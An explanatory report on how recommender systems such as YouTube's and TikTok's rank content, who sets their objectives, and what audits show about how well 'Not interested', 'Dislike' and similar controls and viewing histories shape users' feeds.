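# How far users control what adaptive algorithms do, and how platform optimisation shapes preferences

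## What does a recommender learn from its users, and who decides what it aims at?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, traces the history in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Amazon launched the first widely known large system in the late 1990s, based on the pattern "customers who bought this also bought that". Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies mostly adopted the technique in the 2010s. Recommender systems now order the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, the home pages of YouTube and Disney+, and the suggestions in online shops.

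Recommenders adapt to what people do, so when someone finishes a video today, similar videos are more likely to appear tomorrow. Companies tend to conclude that users decide what they get. Critics answer that software which selects what people see all day also changes what they come to want. Judging either view takes some knowledge of how the system uses a click.

### One recommendation, step by step

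The large platforms' systems differ in detail but share most of their design. When a user opens a feed, the system first gathers candidates, because running the most computationally demanding models on everything on the platform would take too long. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), the candidates from a user's own connections are posts by friends, followed Pages and joined groups. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. The notes to X's published ranking code (X, 2026) describe one pool of recent posts from followed accounts and a larger pool of posts from the whole platform. To search the larger pool, the software represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

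Next, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions in response to each candidate. X's model covers fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, pausing on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. Meta says it uses over 100 prediction models for the Facebook feed.

A feed has only one order, so the system must turn these probabilities into a single number. The usual way is a weighted sum:

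score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Each action's weight determines how much it counts relative to the others. On X, actions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower.

The system then sorts the candidates by score and makes some adjustments. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. TikTok replaces a video that is too similar to its neighbours, such as one that uses the same sound.

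As a user scrolls, the platform logs their response to each item, and engineers use the logs to retrain the models. This creates a feedback loop, in which the system's output changes the behaviour it later learns from. People pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth. The logs also contain no responses to items the system didn't show. Platforms partly fill this gap by exploring, which means showing a user unfamiliar kinds of item to find out whether they appeal. Narayanan notes that exploration may also lead the user to acquire new interests.

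### Same behaviour, different feed

Suppose a feed is ranking two posts, and only likes and replies count. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B has a 0.02 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply. A like always has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
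| Post B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

With equal weights, post A leads by 0.11 to 0.07. With a reply weight of 10, post B leads by 0.52 to 0.20. The order flips once a reply counts for more than twice as much as a like. The user's history and predicted behaviour are the same in both cases, and only the weight, which the user did not choose, has changed.

Real weights have moved much further than that. In 2018 Facebook introduced a measure called "meaningful social interactions", in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Narayanan drew this account from internal documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. Twitter, as X was then called, published its own weights in 2023. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open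 Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, calculates that a reply was worth 27 retweets. Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that the company kept the weights outside the code because it adjusted them often. X's 2026 notes give the formula without the weights, so readers cannot work out which of two posts would rank higher.

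### Who sets the objective

The objective is what the platform sets its system to maximise. When the system combines predictions in a weighted sum, the weights largely define the objective, and engineers usually pick them. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) describes industry practice as mostly "manually designed heuristic formulas". *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) lists Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou among the firms that combine predictions this way. That paper's system instead learns the combination from data, with long-term user satisfaction as the target. This is a step towards long-horizon optimisation, which means choosing items for their effect on total future engagement and not only on the next response. Engineers no longer set the weights, but someone at the company still has to decide what counts as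 satisfaction.

Recommenders commonly aim at engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. The practical reason is that every item shown produces a measurable response within seconds, whereas nobody can trace a user's contentment six months later to one post. The commercial reason is that maximising clicks, likes and shares over the coming weeks and months suits companies that depend on advertising, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's roadmap for better feeds, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Better Feeds* (2025). Subscription services also use such measures. *DRanker* (Khokher, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the success of a new ranking model for the Disney+ home page as a rise of over 1% in the company's key engagement metric and 0.5% in daily active users.

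Two episodes from Narayanan's history show companies setting the objective. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. After misleading thumbnails spread, the company switched to ranking by expected watch time. In early 2021 Facebook used survey answers to train a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. Facebook thus decided how much users' judgments would count.

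Users have some influence over what a recommender aims at. Companies test changes on samples of users and track who comes back, and Instagram reversed some changes in 2022 after an outcry. Meta also says that the importance of each prediction varies from person to person, so reading time may be a better guide for someone who never presses "Like". But tests and outcries are collective pressures, and the company makes the individual adjustments on the user's behalf. Companies also don't fully control the results of the objectives they set. Facebook's 2018 change was meant to favour friends and family, but posts that provoked outrage gained reach instead.

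### Other people's data

A recommender predicts how one person will respond mostly from the behaviour of others, by estimating how similar users responded to similar posts. On TikTok, for example, if you and another user have engaged with the same two videos, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third video that the other user engaged with. YouTube likewise compares each person's viewing habits with those of similar viewers. Facebook's inputs include a post's total likes and comments and the average time people spent viewing it. Someone could therefore behave the same way two weeks running and get a different feed in the second week because other people's behaviour had changed.

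This matters most for newcomers, who have no record. TikTok (2023) says that it starts from the interests a new user expresses. Language and location also help, and the system can match the newcomer to people who share them. The record then grows quickly. Narayanan estimates that an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves more than half a million logged interactions, if videos average 20 seconds and the user skips half of them. Even so, the systems predict individual responses poorly. In 2023 users engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are better at finding which posts will appeal to a group, whether large or niche.

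Grouping users by behaviour can also reveal traits they never declared. Some Black Netflix users complained that the company showed them thumbnails of minor Black characters, as though it had sorted them by race. Netflix replied that it does not ask users their race. Both could be right, because a model can infer something close to race from viewing histories.

The owner also chooses whose behaviour the models learn from. In January 2026, TikTok's Chinese parent ByteDance formed a joint venture to run the app in the United States (Fortune, 2026). In its announcement, on the website of the investment firm Silver Lake, the venture said that it will retrain the recommendation algorithm on US user data. Narayanan observes that training data generally matters more than code in such models, so two different algorithms trained on the same data behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two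 sets of data. If he is right, the retraining could change Americans' feeds even if they do nothing differently.

### Signals and wants

Explicit feedback is what a user gives on purpose to express a view, such as a rating or a press of "Not interested". Implicit feedback is what the platform infers from behaviour, such as finishing or skipping a video. Meta uses a different definition, which counts comments and reshares as explicit. But people usually comment to talk to someone, and the effect on their own feed is a by-product.

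Recommenders learn mostly from implicit feedback because there is far more of it. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches rather than thumbs up or down because completed watches were orders of magnitude more numerous. TikTok's design takes this further, since each swipe provides a signal whether or not the user intends it to.

A second distinction is between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, while a revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they do. The two can differ. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that they later regret watching. Platforms do collect some stated preferences. YouTube surveys viewers about their satisfaction, and Facebook asks whether a post was "worth your time".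 But few people answer such surveys about any given post, so Facebook uses the answers to predict what other content people would find worthwhile, and includes that prediction in the score alongside the others.

### Four properties of control

"Control" can mean several things, and a feature may offer one of them without the rest. Four properties can each be tested.

- **Response.** Does the output change after the user gives a signal? A researcher can run two matched accounts, press a button on only one of them, and compare the feeds.
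- **Breadth.** How widely does the change apply? Hiding a post may remove that post alone, or also others by the same author or on the same topic. The system often has to guess which the user meant. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Pilot*, built an experimental feed tool for the social network Bluesky, and seven participants in their small study ran into a wrong inference about why they had reacted to a post.
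- **Duration.** How long does the change last? On Facebook, "Show more" and "Show less" alter the scores of a post and others like it only "temporarily", in Meta's word, and the company does not specify a period.
- **Objective.** Can the user change what the system maximises, or only supply data to it?

When a user mutes a keyword on X, the system removes every post containing that word before scoring. For "Not interested", the model also estimates the chance that the user would press it on a given post and includes that estimate with the others in the sum. Neither control lets the user decide how much replies should count.

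Controls that change the objective are rarer. Facebook's "Following" option does so by replacing the usual ranking with posts from followed accounts, newest first, but this is the only alternative offered. The Bluesky tool gives users more control by letting them write their own weights, such as +2 for posts that mention a chosen subject. A fixed rule then orders the feed using those weights.

### The two claims

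The first claim is that users get what they ask for. YouTube tells video makers that "the algorithm follows the audience", and that the system adapts as viewers' interests naturally evolve. This assumes both that the output responds to what people do and that what people do expresses what they want. A system could respond to people's behaviour even if that behaviour doesn't express what they want. And as the worked example showed, even a perfectly responsive system can produce different feeds from identical behaviour, depending on its weights.

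The second claim is that the system causes a preference shift, meaning a change in what users want rather than in what they are shown. In *Lately, my algorithm is trash*, Mineo (2026) asked Harvard faculty whether we are shaping our feeds or they are shaping us. Emily Weinstein, who studies teenagers' use of technology, answered that both happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein likes recommendations that spare him hockey and Jell-O, but worries about those that exploit a person's lack of information or short-term focus. His worry does not require a preference shift, since a system can exploit a weakness without changing the person's tastes.

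The two claims are compatible but need different experiments. A researcher can test the first by changing a user's signals and recording how the feed responds. Testing the second requires changing the feed and measuring how the user's preferences change, preferably with a measure taken outside the feed, because someone who is shown more cooking videos will probably watch more of them even if their interest in cooking hasn't grown.

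## Do "Not interested" and "Dislike" buttons work?

A simple way to test whether a recommender follows users' instructions is to reject something and see what it recommends next. YouTube offers four ways to do this. A viewer can click "Dislike" under a video, choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" from the menu on a recommendation, or delete a video from their watch history. TikTok users can long-press a video and choose "Not interested". The companies promise little about the effect. YouTube's help page *Manage your recommendations & search results* says such feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations".

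Outside researchers' findings on the buttons look contradictory. *Does this button work?*, a September 2022 report by the non-profit Mozilla, found that "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations on YouTube. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) found that the same button removed 88% of them from the homepage. Both teams collected data in 2022, so a redesign of the site is unlikely to explain the gap.

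### Mozilla's volunteers

Mozilla's volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each person to a group. For all but one group, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video on YouTube. In four groups, clicking the button sent YouTube one of the four signals above. In a placebo group, clicking it sent nothing. Random assignment matters because people who choose "Don't recommend channel" probably differ from people who choose "Dislike", and comparing self-selected users would mix that difference with the effect of the buttons.

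According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 volunteers. Each time someone rejected a video, the researchers paired it with the videos that YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. Research assistants reviewed about 44,000 pairs and labelled the new video a "bad recommendation" if it was too similar to the rejected one. Mozilla also trained a model on these labels to estimate the similarity of the more than 160 million remaining pairs. In the placebo group, about 2.3% of recommendations were bad.

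The main result for each control is the share of bad recommendations it prevented:

share prevented = 1 − (bad rate with the signal ÷ bad rate with the placebo)

"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, deleting a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. If those percentages held across all recommendations, "Don't recommend channel" would reduce bad ones from 23 per thousand to about 13, and "Dislike" would reduce them to about 20. However, the percentages come from the labelled pairs, and the team selected most of these to include many likely matches, so 22% of the pairs were bad. The sample therefore doesn't represent an ordinary feed, but the groups can still be compared with one another.

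One volunteer watched a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week, then deleted it from their history. Over the following months, YouTube kept recommending videos in the same format, about people who drank a lava lamp or ate 25 packs of silica gel. At one point it recommended the cookie dough video again.

"Don't recommend channel" has the plainest meaning of the four controls, so its failures are the easiest to identify. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that the button cut recommendations from the rejected video's channel by roughly three quarters, from about 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group to about 0.1%. Volunteers may have caused some of the remaining recommendations themselves, for example by finding the channel through search and watching it again, but Mozilla doubted that this explained every case. The effect of the controls did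 not change significantly over time. Bad recommendations did become rarer over the weeks, but this was a general decline, perhaps because popular content changes and old interests count for less.

YouTube disputed the standard by which Mozilla judged the buttons. According to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, a spokeswoman told the New York Times that YouTube's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since doing so could create echo chambers. If "Not interested" applies to only one video, the button has not failed when YouTube recommends a similar video from another channel, though a user who wanted to avoid the whole subject would think it had. YouTube's reply does not explain why people were still recommended videos from channels they had explicitly rejected.

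### Test accounts on YouTube

Volunteers are hard to control because they can reject a video and watch a similar one an hour later, or use YouTube's own buttons alongside the one under study. Liu and colleagues therefore used sock puppet accounts, which researchers operate with software to test how a platform responds.

The team ran 140 accounts in August 2022, and 139 completed the test. On each account, the team played 40 videos, each for up to half an hour, from channels on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), the American political left or the American political right. Before this, the chosen topic made up 2% to 11% of the top ten homepage recommendations, depending on the topic. Afterwards it made up 20% to 37%. The team then tried to remove the topic from each account's recommendations by repeating one method 40 times, except in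 a control group, where it only refreshed the homepage.

The table gives the average change in the topic's share of recommendations across the four topics.

| Method | Homepage | Beside a playing video |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" on recommended videos | −88% | −9% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% | −20% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" on recommended videos | −49% | −2% |
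| Dislike videos already watched | −45% | +24% |
| Watch politically neutral news instead | −38% | −1% |
| Open recommended videos and dislike them | −30% | −17% |
| Only refresh the homepage | +32% | −2% |

Each average combines four small samples, each with only 50 recommendations per topic and method (ten from each of five accounts). The homepage result for "Not interested" is too large to attribute to chance. For example, antitheism's share of recommendations fell from 42% to 2%, or from 21 in 50 to one. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. None of the changes beside a playing video was statistically significant, so the 24% rise after dislikes is not evidence that disliking videos leads to more recommendations on the same topic.

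The contrast between the two pages fits YouTube's statement that homepage recommendations rely mainly on a person's watch history, while suggestions for what to play next rely mainly on the video already playing. The researchers always collected the play-next suggestions beside the same on-topic video, so even after 40 attempts to remove the topic, that video was still a signal to recommend it. They concluded that someone who keeps watching videos on a subject should not expect any button to clear it from the sidebar.

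YouTube generalised more from "Not interested" than from "Don't recommend channel". After repeated use of "Don't recommend channel", at most 2% of an account's homepage recommendations came from channels it had rejected, but between 16% and 24% came from other channels on the same topic. After repeated use of "Not interested", none came from the rejected channels and between 0% and 10% came from other channels on the topic. YouTube may not intend "Not interested" to filter out a topic, but 40 attempts in a row to use it came close to doing so.

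### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Testing the buttons on TikTok is also difficult because two new accounts that behave the same way can still receive quite different videos. If one account presses "Not interested" and another skips, any difference between their feeds may be partly due to what they happened to see earlier. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by cloning accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*.

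The researchers, from Northeastern University, ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages the app sends to TikTok's servers about what the user has watched or skipped. They then altered the messages to appear to come from a new account and resent them. The servers registered the full viewing history for the new account, although it had watched nothing. To check the method, the team made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each, without reporting any views. The clones' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's, and much more than those of three accounts without a history. Clones start from the same record but do not receive identical videos, because TikTok's selection is partly random.

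Each run of the experiment had three phases of 200 videos:

1. **Building an interest.** An account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through its main feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. The topic was cooking, fitness or sports betting.
2. **Rejecting it.** The team made four clones of that account. Two of them skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested", so the click had to outweigh a sign of interest.
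3. **Ending the rejection.** One account of each pair carried on as before. Its twin watched every video on the topic and marked none.

The team did five runs for each of the three topics, fifteen in all. In the first phase, TikTok quickly began showing more videos on each topic. Cooking and sports betting each came to fill 44.5% of the feed, and fitness 38%. In accounts that skipped everything, cooking filled 8.5% of the feed and the other two topics 1.5% each.

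Before the full set of runs, the researchers did a simpler test on one topic, cooking. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". Pressing the button thus cut the topic's share by 84% compared with continuing to watch, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history.

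The main runs were less uniform:

| Topic | "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

In the runs where "Not interested" did not win, the two methods performed about equally, and both reduced the topic.

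The researchers counted a "relapse" when an account that had stopped rejecting the topic, and now watched every video on it, received significantly more of it than its twin, which was still rejecting it. Nobody tested what would have happened if the account had scrolled past those videos instead. Some news reports left out the condition that the account watched every video. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* describes the design correctly but opens by warning that rejected topics may reappear "within minutes after stopping". In Hungary, PCWPlus' *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel" gombja* reported that the videos can return within minutes once a user stops marking them, and in Bahrain, Al-Bilad's *زر "غير مهتم" في "تيك توك" يخيب ظنون المستخدمين* (2026) reported much the same.

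Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the person. Someone who has regained an interest in cooking would want the feed to show it again, but someone trying to give up gambling who watches a few betting clips in a weak moment would want their earlier clicks to still count. TikTok receives the same signals from both. "Not interested" protected against relapse better than skipping, with relapses in five of fifteen runs compared with eleven for skipping. A relapse was counted only if the difference between a single pair of accounts passed a strict statistical test, so some of the topic may also have returned in runs without a counted relapse.

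### How 11% and 88% can both be right

The most obvious difference is persistence. Only 6,147 of Mozilla's volunteers rejected any video, and they rejected about five each over a period of up to seven months, on whatever subjects they liked. The Michigan accounts made 40 attempts against a single topic within a few hours. The TikTok accounts marked every video on their topic as it appeared. A recommender that treats one click as weak evidence and dozens of consistent clicks as strong evidence would produce a low figure for the volunteers and a high one for the software. None of the three teams varied only the number of clicks, so there is no good estimate of how many a user needs.

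A few clicks might do little partly because of how recommender systems are trained. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) observe that the models that gather candidates are mainly trained to predict what a user will respond to positively, and that their training objective often ignores rejections. Such a model can keep supplying videos similar to a rejected one, leaving later stages to rank them lower. The researchers added a term to the objective that rewards the model for not recommending rejected items. They tested the change successfully on a large commercial system, and simulations showed that it made the system more responsive to negative feedback. Weak buttons are therefore partly the result of design choices, which a company can change.

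The audits also looked at different pages. The 88% applies only to YouTube's homepage, while Mozilla's overall figures combine the homepage with the sidebar, where the Michigan researchers found no significant effect from any method. Mozilla also found the controls slightly more effective on the homepage, so including the sidebar lowers its overall figures.

The studies also measured similarity in different ways. Mozilla's assistants compared each recommendation with a specific rejected video. Liu and colleagues classified whole channels by topic, so a channel counted as alt-right even when it posted a music video. Kaplan and colleagues had ChatGPT decide whether a video was about the topic from its description, hashtags and similar text. In a check against human judges, this method missed about a fifth of cooking videos.

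The starting levels differed even more than the definitions. Bad recommendations made up 2.3% of what Mozilla's placebo group saw, whereas the test accounts' topic had been deliberately raised to between a fifth and almost half of the feed. Most of those videos appeared because of what the account had watched, and later signals could reverse that. But on TikTok, cooking videos made up 8.5% of the feed even for accounts that skipped everything, presumably because cooking is popular. If a volunteer rejected a video on a similarly popular subject, some of the later recommendations may have had little to do with their history, so a button had less to undo. This probably explains some of the gap, though no one has tested how much.

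The other videos people watch also affect their recommendations. A volunteer who rejected one Fox News clip and watched another the next day sent contradictory signals, and Mozilla acknowledges that such behaviour could justify further recommendations on the subject. The Michigan accounts, by contrast, watched nothing else while they were pressing "Not interested". This difference matters because, in the third phase on TikTok, watching the topic without rejecting it sometimes overrode the rejection of 200 videos. In Mozilla's study, volunteers in the placebo group could also still press YouTube's own buttons, which would have narrowed the measured difference between the groups.

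In Mozilla's experiment, "Don't recommend channel" worked best and "Not interested" worst, but the Michigan accounts had far more success with "Not interested". A channel block affects only one channel, which explains why it could not clear a topic that many channels cover, but not why it also did best in Mozilla's data when the rejected and recommended videos came from different channels. Perhaps a single channel block has more effect than a single "Not interested", which becomes more effective only with repetition. That would fit both results, but neither experiment was designed to test it.

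For someone who wants a subject gone from the homepage or the For You feed, the evidence favours pressing "Not interested" every time the subject appears and not watching videos about it. Pressing the button occasionally while watching as usual will probably change little.

### What test accounts cannot show

Sock puppet accounts don't get tired of pressing a button or upset by the videos that still get through, so an experiment with them can show that a signal changes a feed, but not that the change is enough for real users. Kaplan and colleagues note that even a statistically significant effect in their results can fall short of what users expect. A person recovering from an eating disorder, for example, might regard one fitness video in twenty as a failure. The accounts in their study also had a single interest and never took up a new one while rejecting it. Real users may find something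 they prefer, which could push out the unwanted topic faster than rejection alone.

Platforms may also fail to register what the software does. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments on TikTok's website, then used European data protection law to request the company's records of their accounts. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts that people used only through the website had the same gap, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. An audit of the website could therefore conclude that TikTok gives likes no weight when TikTok had never recorded them. The Northeastern team used the mobile app, which makes this error less likely. TikTok also banned five of the accounts during the study and fifteen more after it.

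Mosnar and colleagues found that results also depended on how similarity was measured. They compared the feeds of accounts in different countries. When they scored pairs of videos by the proportion of hashtags in common, accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar as accounts in the same country. When a single shared or overlapping hashtag was enough, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80 to 90% within a country. Findings can also go out of date. The team's ranking of the signals that influence TikTok differed from the one that other researchers had published about three years earlier.

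Researchers can make bot accounts behave more like people. Kaplan and colleagues' bots went through a few hundred videos, whereas the accounts in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used the app for about an hour a day over 15 days, and a model predicted which videos each simulated person would watch. However lifelike the accounts are, only people can report whether a feed has become one they want.

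### Who knows about the buttons

Even a control that works in an experiment can't help people who haven't noticed it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who had used YouTube, excluded those who failed attention checks, and weighted the rest to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult US users. The usage figures cover people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations. The ratings, from 1 to 5, come from those who had used the button to deal with such recommendations.

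| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it on unwanted recommendations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The best-known button was among the less effective in both YouTube audits, and 44% of users did not know about the control that worked best for the test accounts. "Don't recommend channel" was rated highest and deletion from the history second, the same order as in Mozilla's experiment. This gives some reason to think that Mozilla's conditions, a few rejections spread through normal viewing, are closer to how people use these controls.

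Mozilla's own survey of more than 2,700 people was more negative. DataEthics reports that 39.3% of respondents felt the controls had no effect at all. These people had chosen to answer a survey about controlling YouTube's recommendations, so they were probably more dissatisfied than the average viewer. Many described working by trial and error, which is understandable when users can't see what a button has changed. Users usually cannot tell whether a control works at all. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) reports a New York lawsuit alleging that TikTok gave some minors non-functional safety features in experiments. TikTok disputes the allegation.

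People give much more feedback when it takes fewer clicks. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the button in Mozilla's extension took one. Mozilla reported that volunteers who saw the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those who did not. A few very active people made that difference statistically uncertain, but without them the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was clear. Mozilla also recommends labels that state the result, such as blocking future recommendations on a topic, rather than labels that only express an opinion. Some platforms have since added topic settings and written instructions that come closer to this.

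YouTube has begun to change the buttons. In a test that Android Authority covered in December 2025, it merged "Dislike" and "Not interested" on Shorts, its short-video format, after hearing that many people used them interchangeably or were unsure how they differed. On 25 June 2026 it announced that it would remove "Dislike" from Shorts. It said that a dislike could mean anything from bad sound to a matter of taste, and that "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel" were more precise. According to PPC Land, viewers who choose "Not interested" will now be asked why, while longer videos keep the "Dislike" button. If viewers give a reason, the system might not have to infer what they objected to. But the two remaining options are in a three-dot menu, and far fewer people in the Michigan survey knew about them than about "Dislike".

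## How much of a feed follows from what the user has done?

Apart from any buttons a user presses, a recommender can use the history of what they watched, skipped, liked and followed. Researchers can test how much of a feed this history accounts for in two ways. They can give accounts on the same platform different histories and compare their feeds, or they can keep the users the same, change the recommender, and see whether the feeds change.

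The two comparisons can suggest different causes for the same feed. Suppose recommender A fills 40% of a cooking fan's feed with cooking videos, recommender B fills 80%, and both give everyone else 10%. Being a fan adds 30 percentage points under A and 70 under B. Switching from A to B adds 40 points for the fan and nothing for anyone else. Both the fan's history and the choice of recommender explain a large part of the fan's 80% under B, and no single percentage divides responsibility between them. Any figure for the user's share applies only to the recommender that was running at the time.

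### Which signals move TikTok's feed

*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) used pairs of sock puppet accounts on TikTok's website in the summer of 2021. Both accounts in a pair scrolled through the same number of posts, but one also took an extra action, such as liking certain videos. When both accounts only scrolled, about two thirds of the posts in their feeds still differed. An action was therefore judged to affect the feed only if it made the two feeds differ by more than that.

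All the signals tested had some effect on the feed. Following a creator had the largest, then watching a video for longer, then liking it, although the last two were almost level and the paper's abstract puts them in the opposite order. Likes that fitted a consistent set of interests had more effect than random likes. Location also had an effect, since two accounts connecting from the United States had more posts in common than one connecting from the United States and one from Canada, even though none of them had interacted with anything.

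Boeker and Urman were uneasy about how strongly watching a video influences the feed. They pointed out that people can take back a like or unfollow a creator but can't "unwatch" a video, and that someone may linger over a disturbing clip without wanting more.

When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the 2021 experiments in early 2025, watching videos influenced the feed most, and following accounts came second. Playing a matching video four times had a marked effect, but playing it twice had little more effect than playing it once. The feeds of accounts that behaved identically were also less alike than in 2021, with a similarity of about 10% compared with 35%, though the two teams measured similarity slightly differently.

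How much of this reflects a change at TikTok is unclear. In some of the earlier tests, the accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to be interested in for less time than the others, which would have made the result for watching less reliable. The newer ranking may understate the effect of likes and follows, since TikTok's website often failed to record them. Both studies found that a feed adapts to watching alone, without any deliberate instruction from the user.

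### How much of the feed matches the record

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) studied records from real people rather than software accounts, whose simulated tastes are crude. An earlier research project had collected the records from 347 TikTok users, who requested their data under European law and donated it. The records show which videos each person viewed and how they interacted with them. The team analysed the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 donors who had viewed at least that many.

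For each video, the researchers checked whether anything in the person's earlier record could explain it. A video passed if, for example, it came from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or if it shared a hashtag with one of those 50 that the person had liked or watched to the end. Similar tests covered favourites and followed accounts. The researchers treated videos that failed every test as exploration by TikTok.

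A little over half the videos passed the tests. Some matches are coincidences, so the team shuffled the videos among the donors and ran the tests again, and about 20% still passed. After adjusting for coincidence, the researchers concluded that TikTok drew on users' interests for 30% to 50% of these early recommendations. For five bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed at random, 31% of the videos passed before any such adjustment.

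The estimate could be too low or too high. TikTok may have picked a video because similar users enjoyed it, and the tests would miss this if the video shared no hashtag or creator with the person's record. But a hashtag that was popular for a few weeks, or in one country, would produce more matches within one person's feed than in the shuffled feeds, and some of those matches would have nothing to do with the person's interests.

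Vombatkere and colleagues also concluded that likes and follows were the main drivers of personalisation. The quarter of users with the most matches had liked 14% of their videos, and 30% of their videos came from accounts they followed. For the quarter with the fewest matches, the figures were 3% and 2%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the tests themselves used likes and follows. Someone who likes many videos gives later videos more chances to match, and so would score higher even if TikTok ignored likes.

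Newer audits have produced figures in the same range or higher, but they did not count the same thing.

| Study | Accounts | What counted as a match | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vombatkere and colleagues | Real users | A link to the user's own record | 30–50% |
| Mosnar and colleagues | Bots, 2025 | A hashtag from a list of popular interests | About 36% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Bots on the mobile app | One chosen topic | 38–44.5% |
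| *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* | Bots, 2025 | A polarising topic or cooking | About 70% |

The list used to calculate the 36% included "love", "fun" and "cute", which many videos would match even without personalisation. The 70% covers two interests combined, one of them very popular. Some of the remainder has little to do with exploration, since about one in four videos that Mosnar and colleagues encountered in early 2025 was an advertisement.

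### Equal interest, unequal feeds

An average also doesn't show how much results differ between topics. One part of *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* used 32 accounts, eight each for flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change and US politics. The accounts on each topic were split evenly between the two sides of the argument. Each account first searched for its topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its side. Over the next 15 days, it did the same with any video in its feed that matched its side or was about cooking, and skipped the rest.

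| Topic | Videos on the topic that the eight accounts received |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

The accounts followed the same rules but got very different results. TikTok seemed to respond to the interests shown by the politics accounts but ignore those shown by the climate accounts. Popularity doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the leading hashtags for vaccination and US politics had similar numbers of uses. The researchers suspect that TikTok handles subjects prone to misinformation differently. If so, the policy may well be sensible, but TikTok chose it, not the user, and it seems to have affected accounts representing people who take climate change seriously as well as those representing people who deny it. TikTok may not have registered the likes because the audit used the website, but this would apply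 to all four topics.

Four more accounts, run in January 2026, watched a balanced mix of political videos from the left and the right. They still received far more videos opposing right-wing politics than supporting it, and the imbalance grew slightly over time. The news that month may have been responsible.

### Copies of real viewers on YouTube

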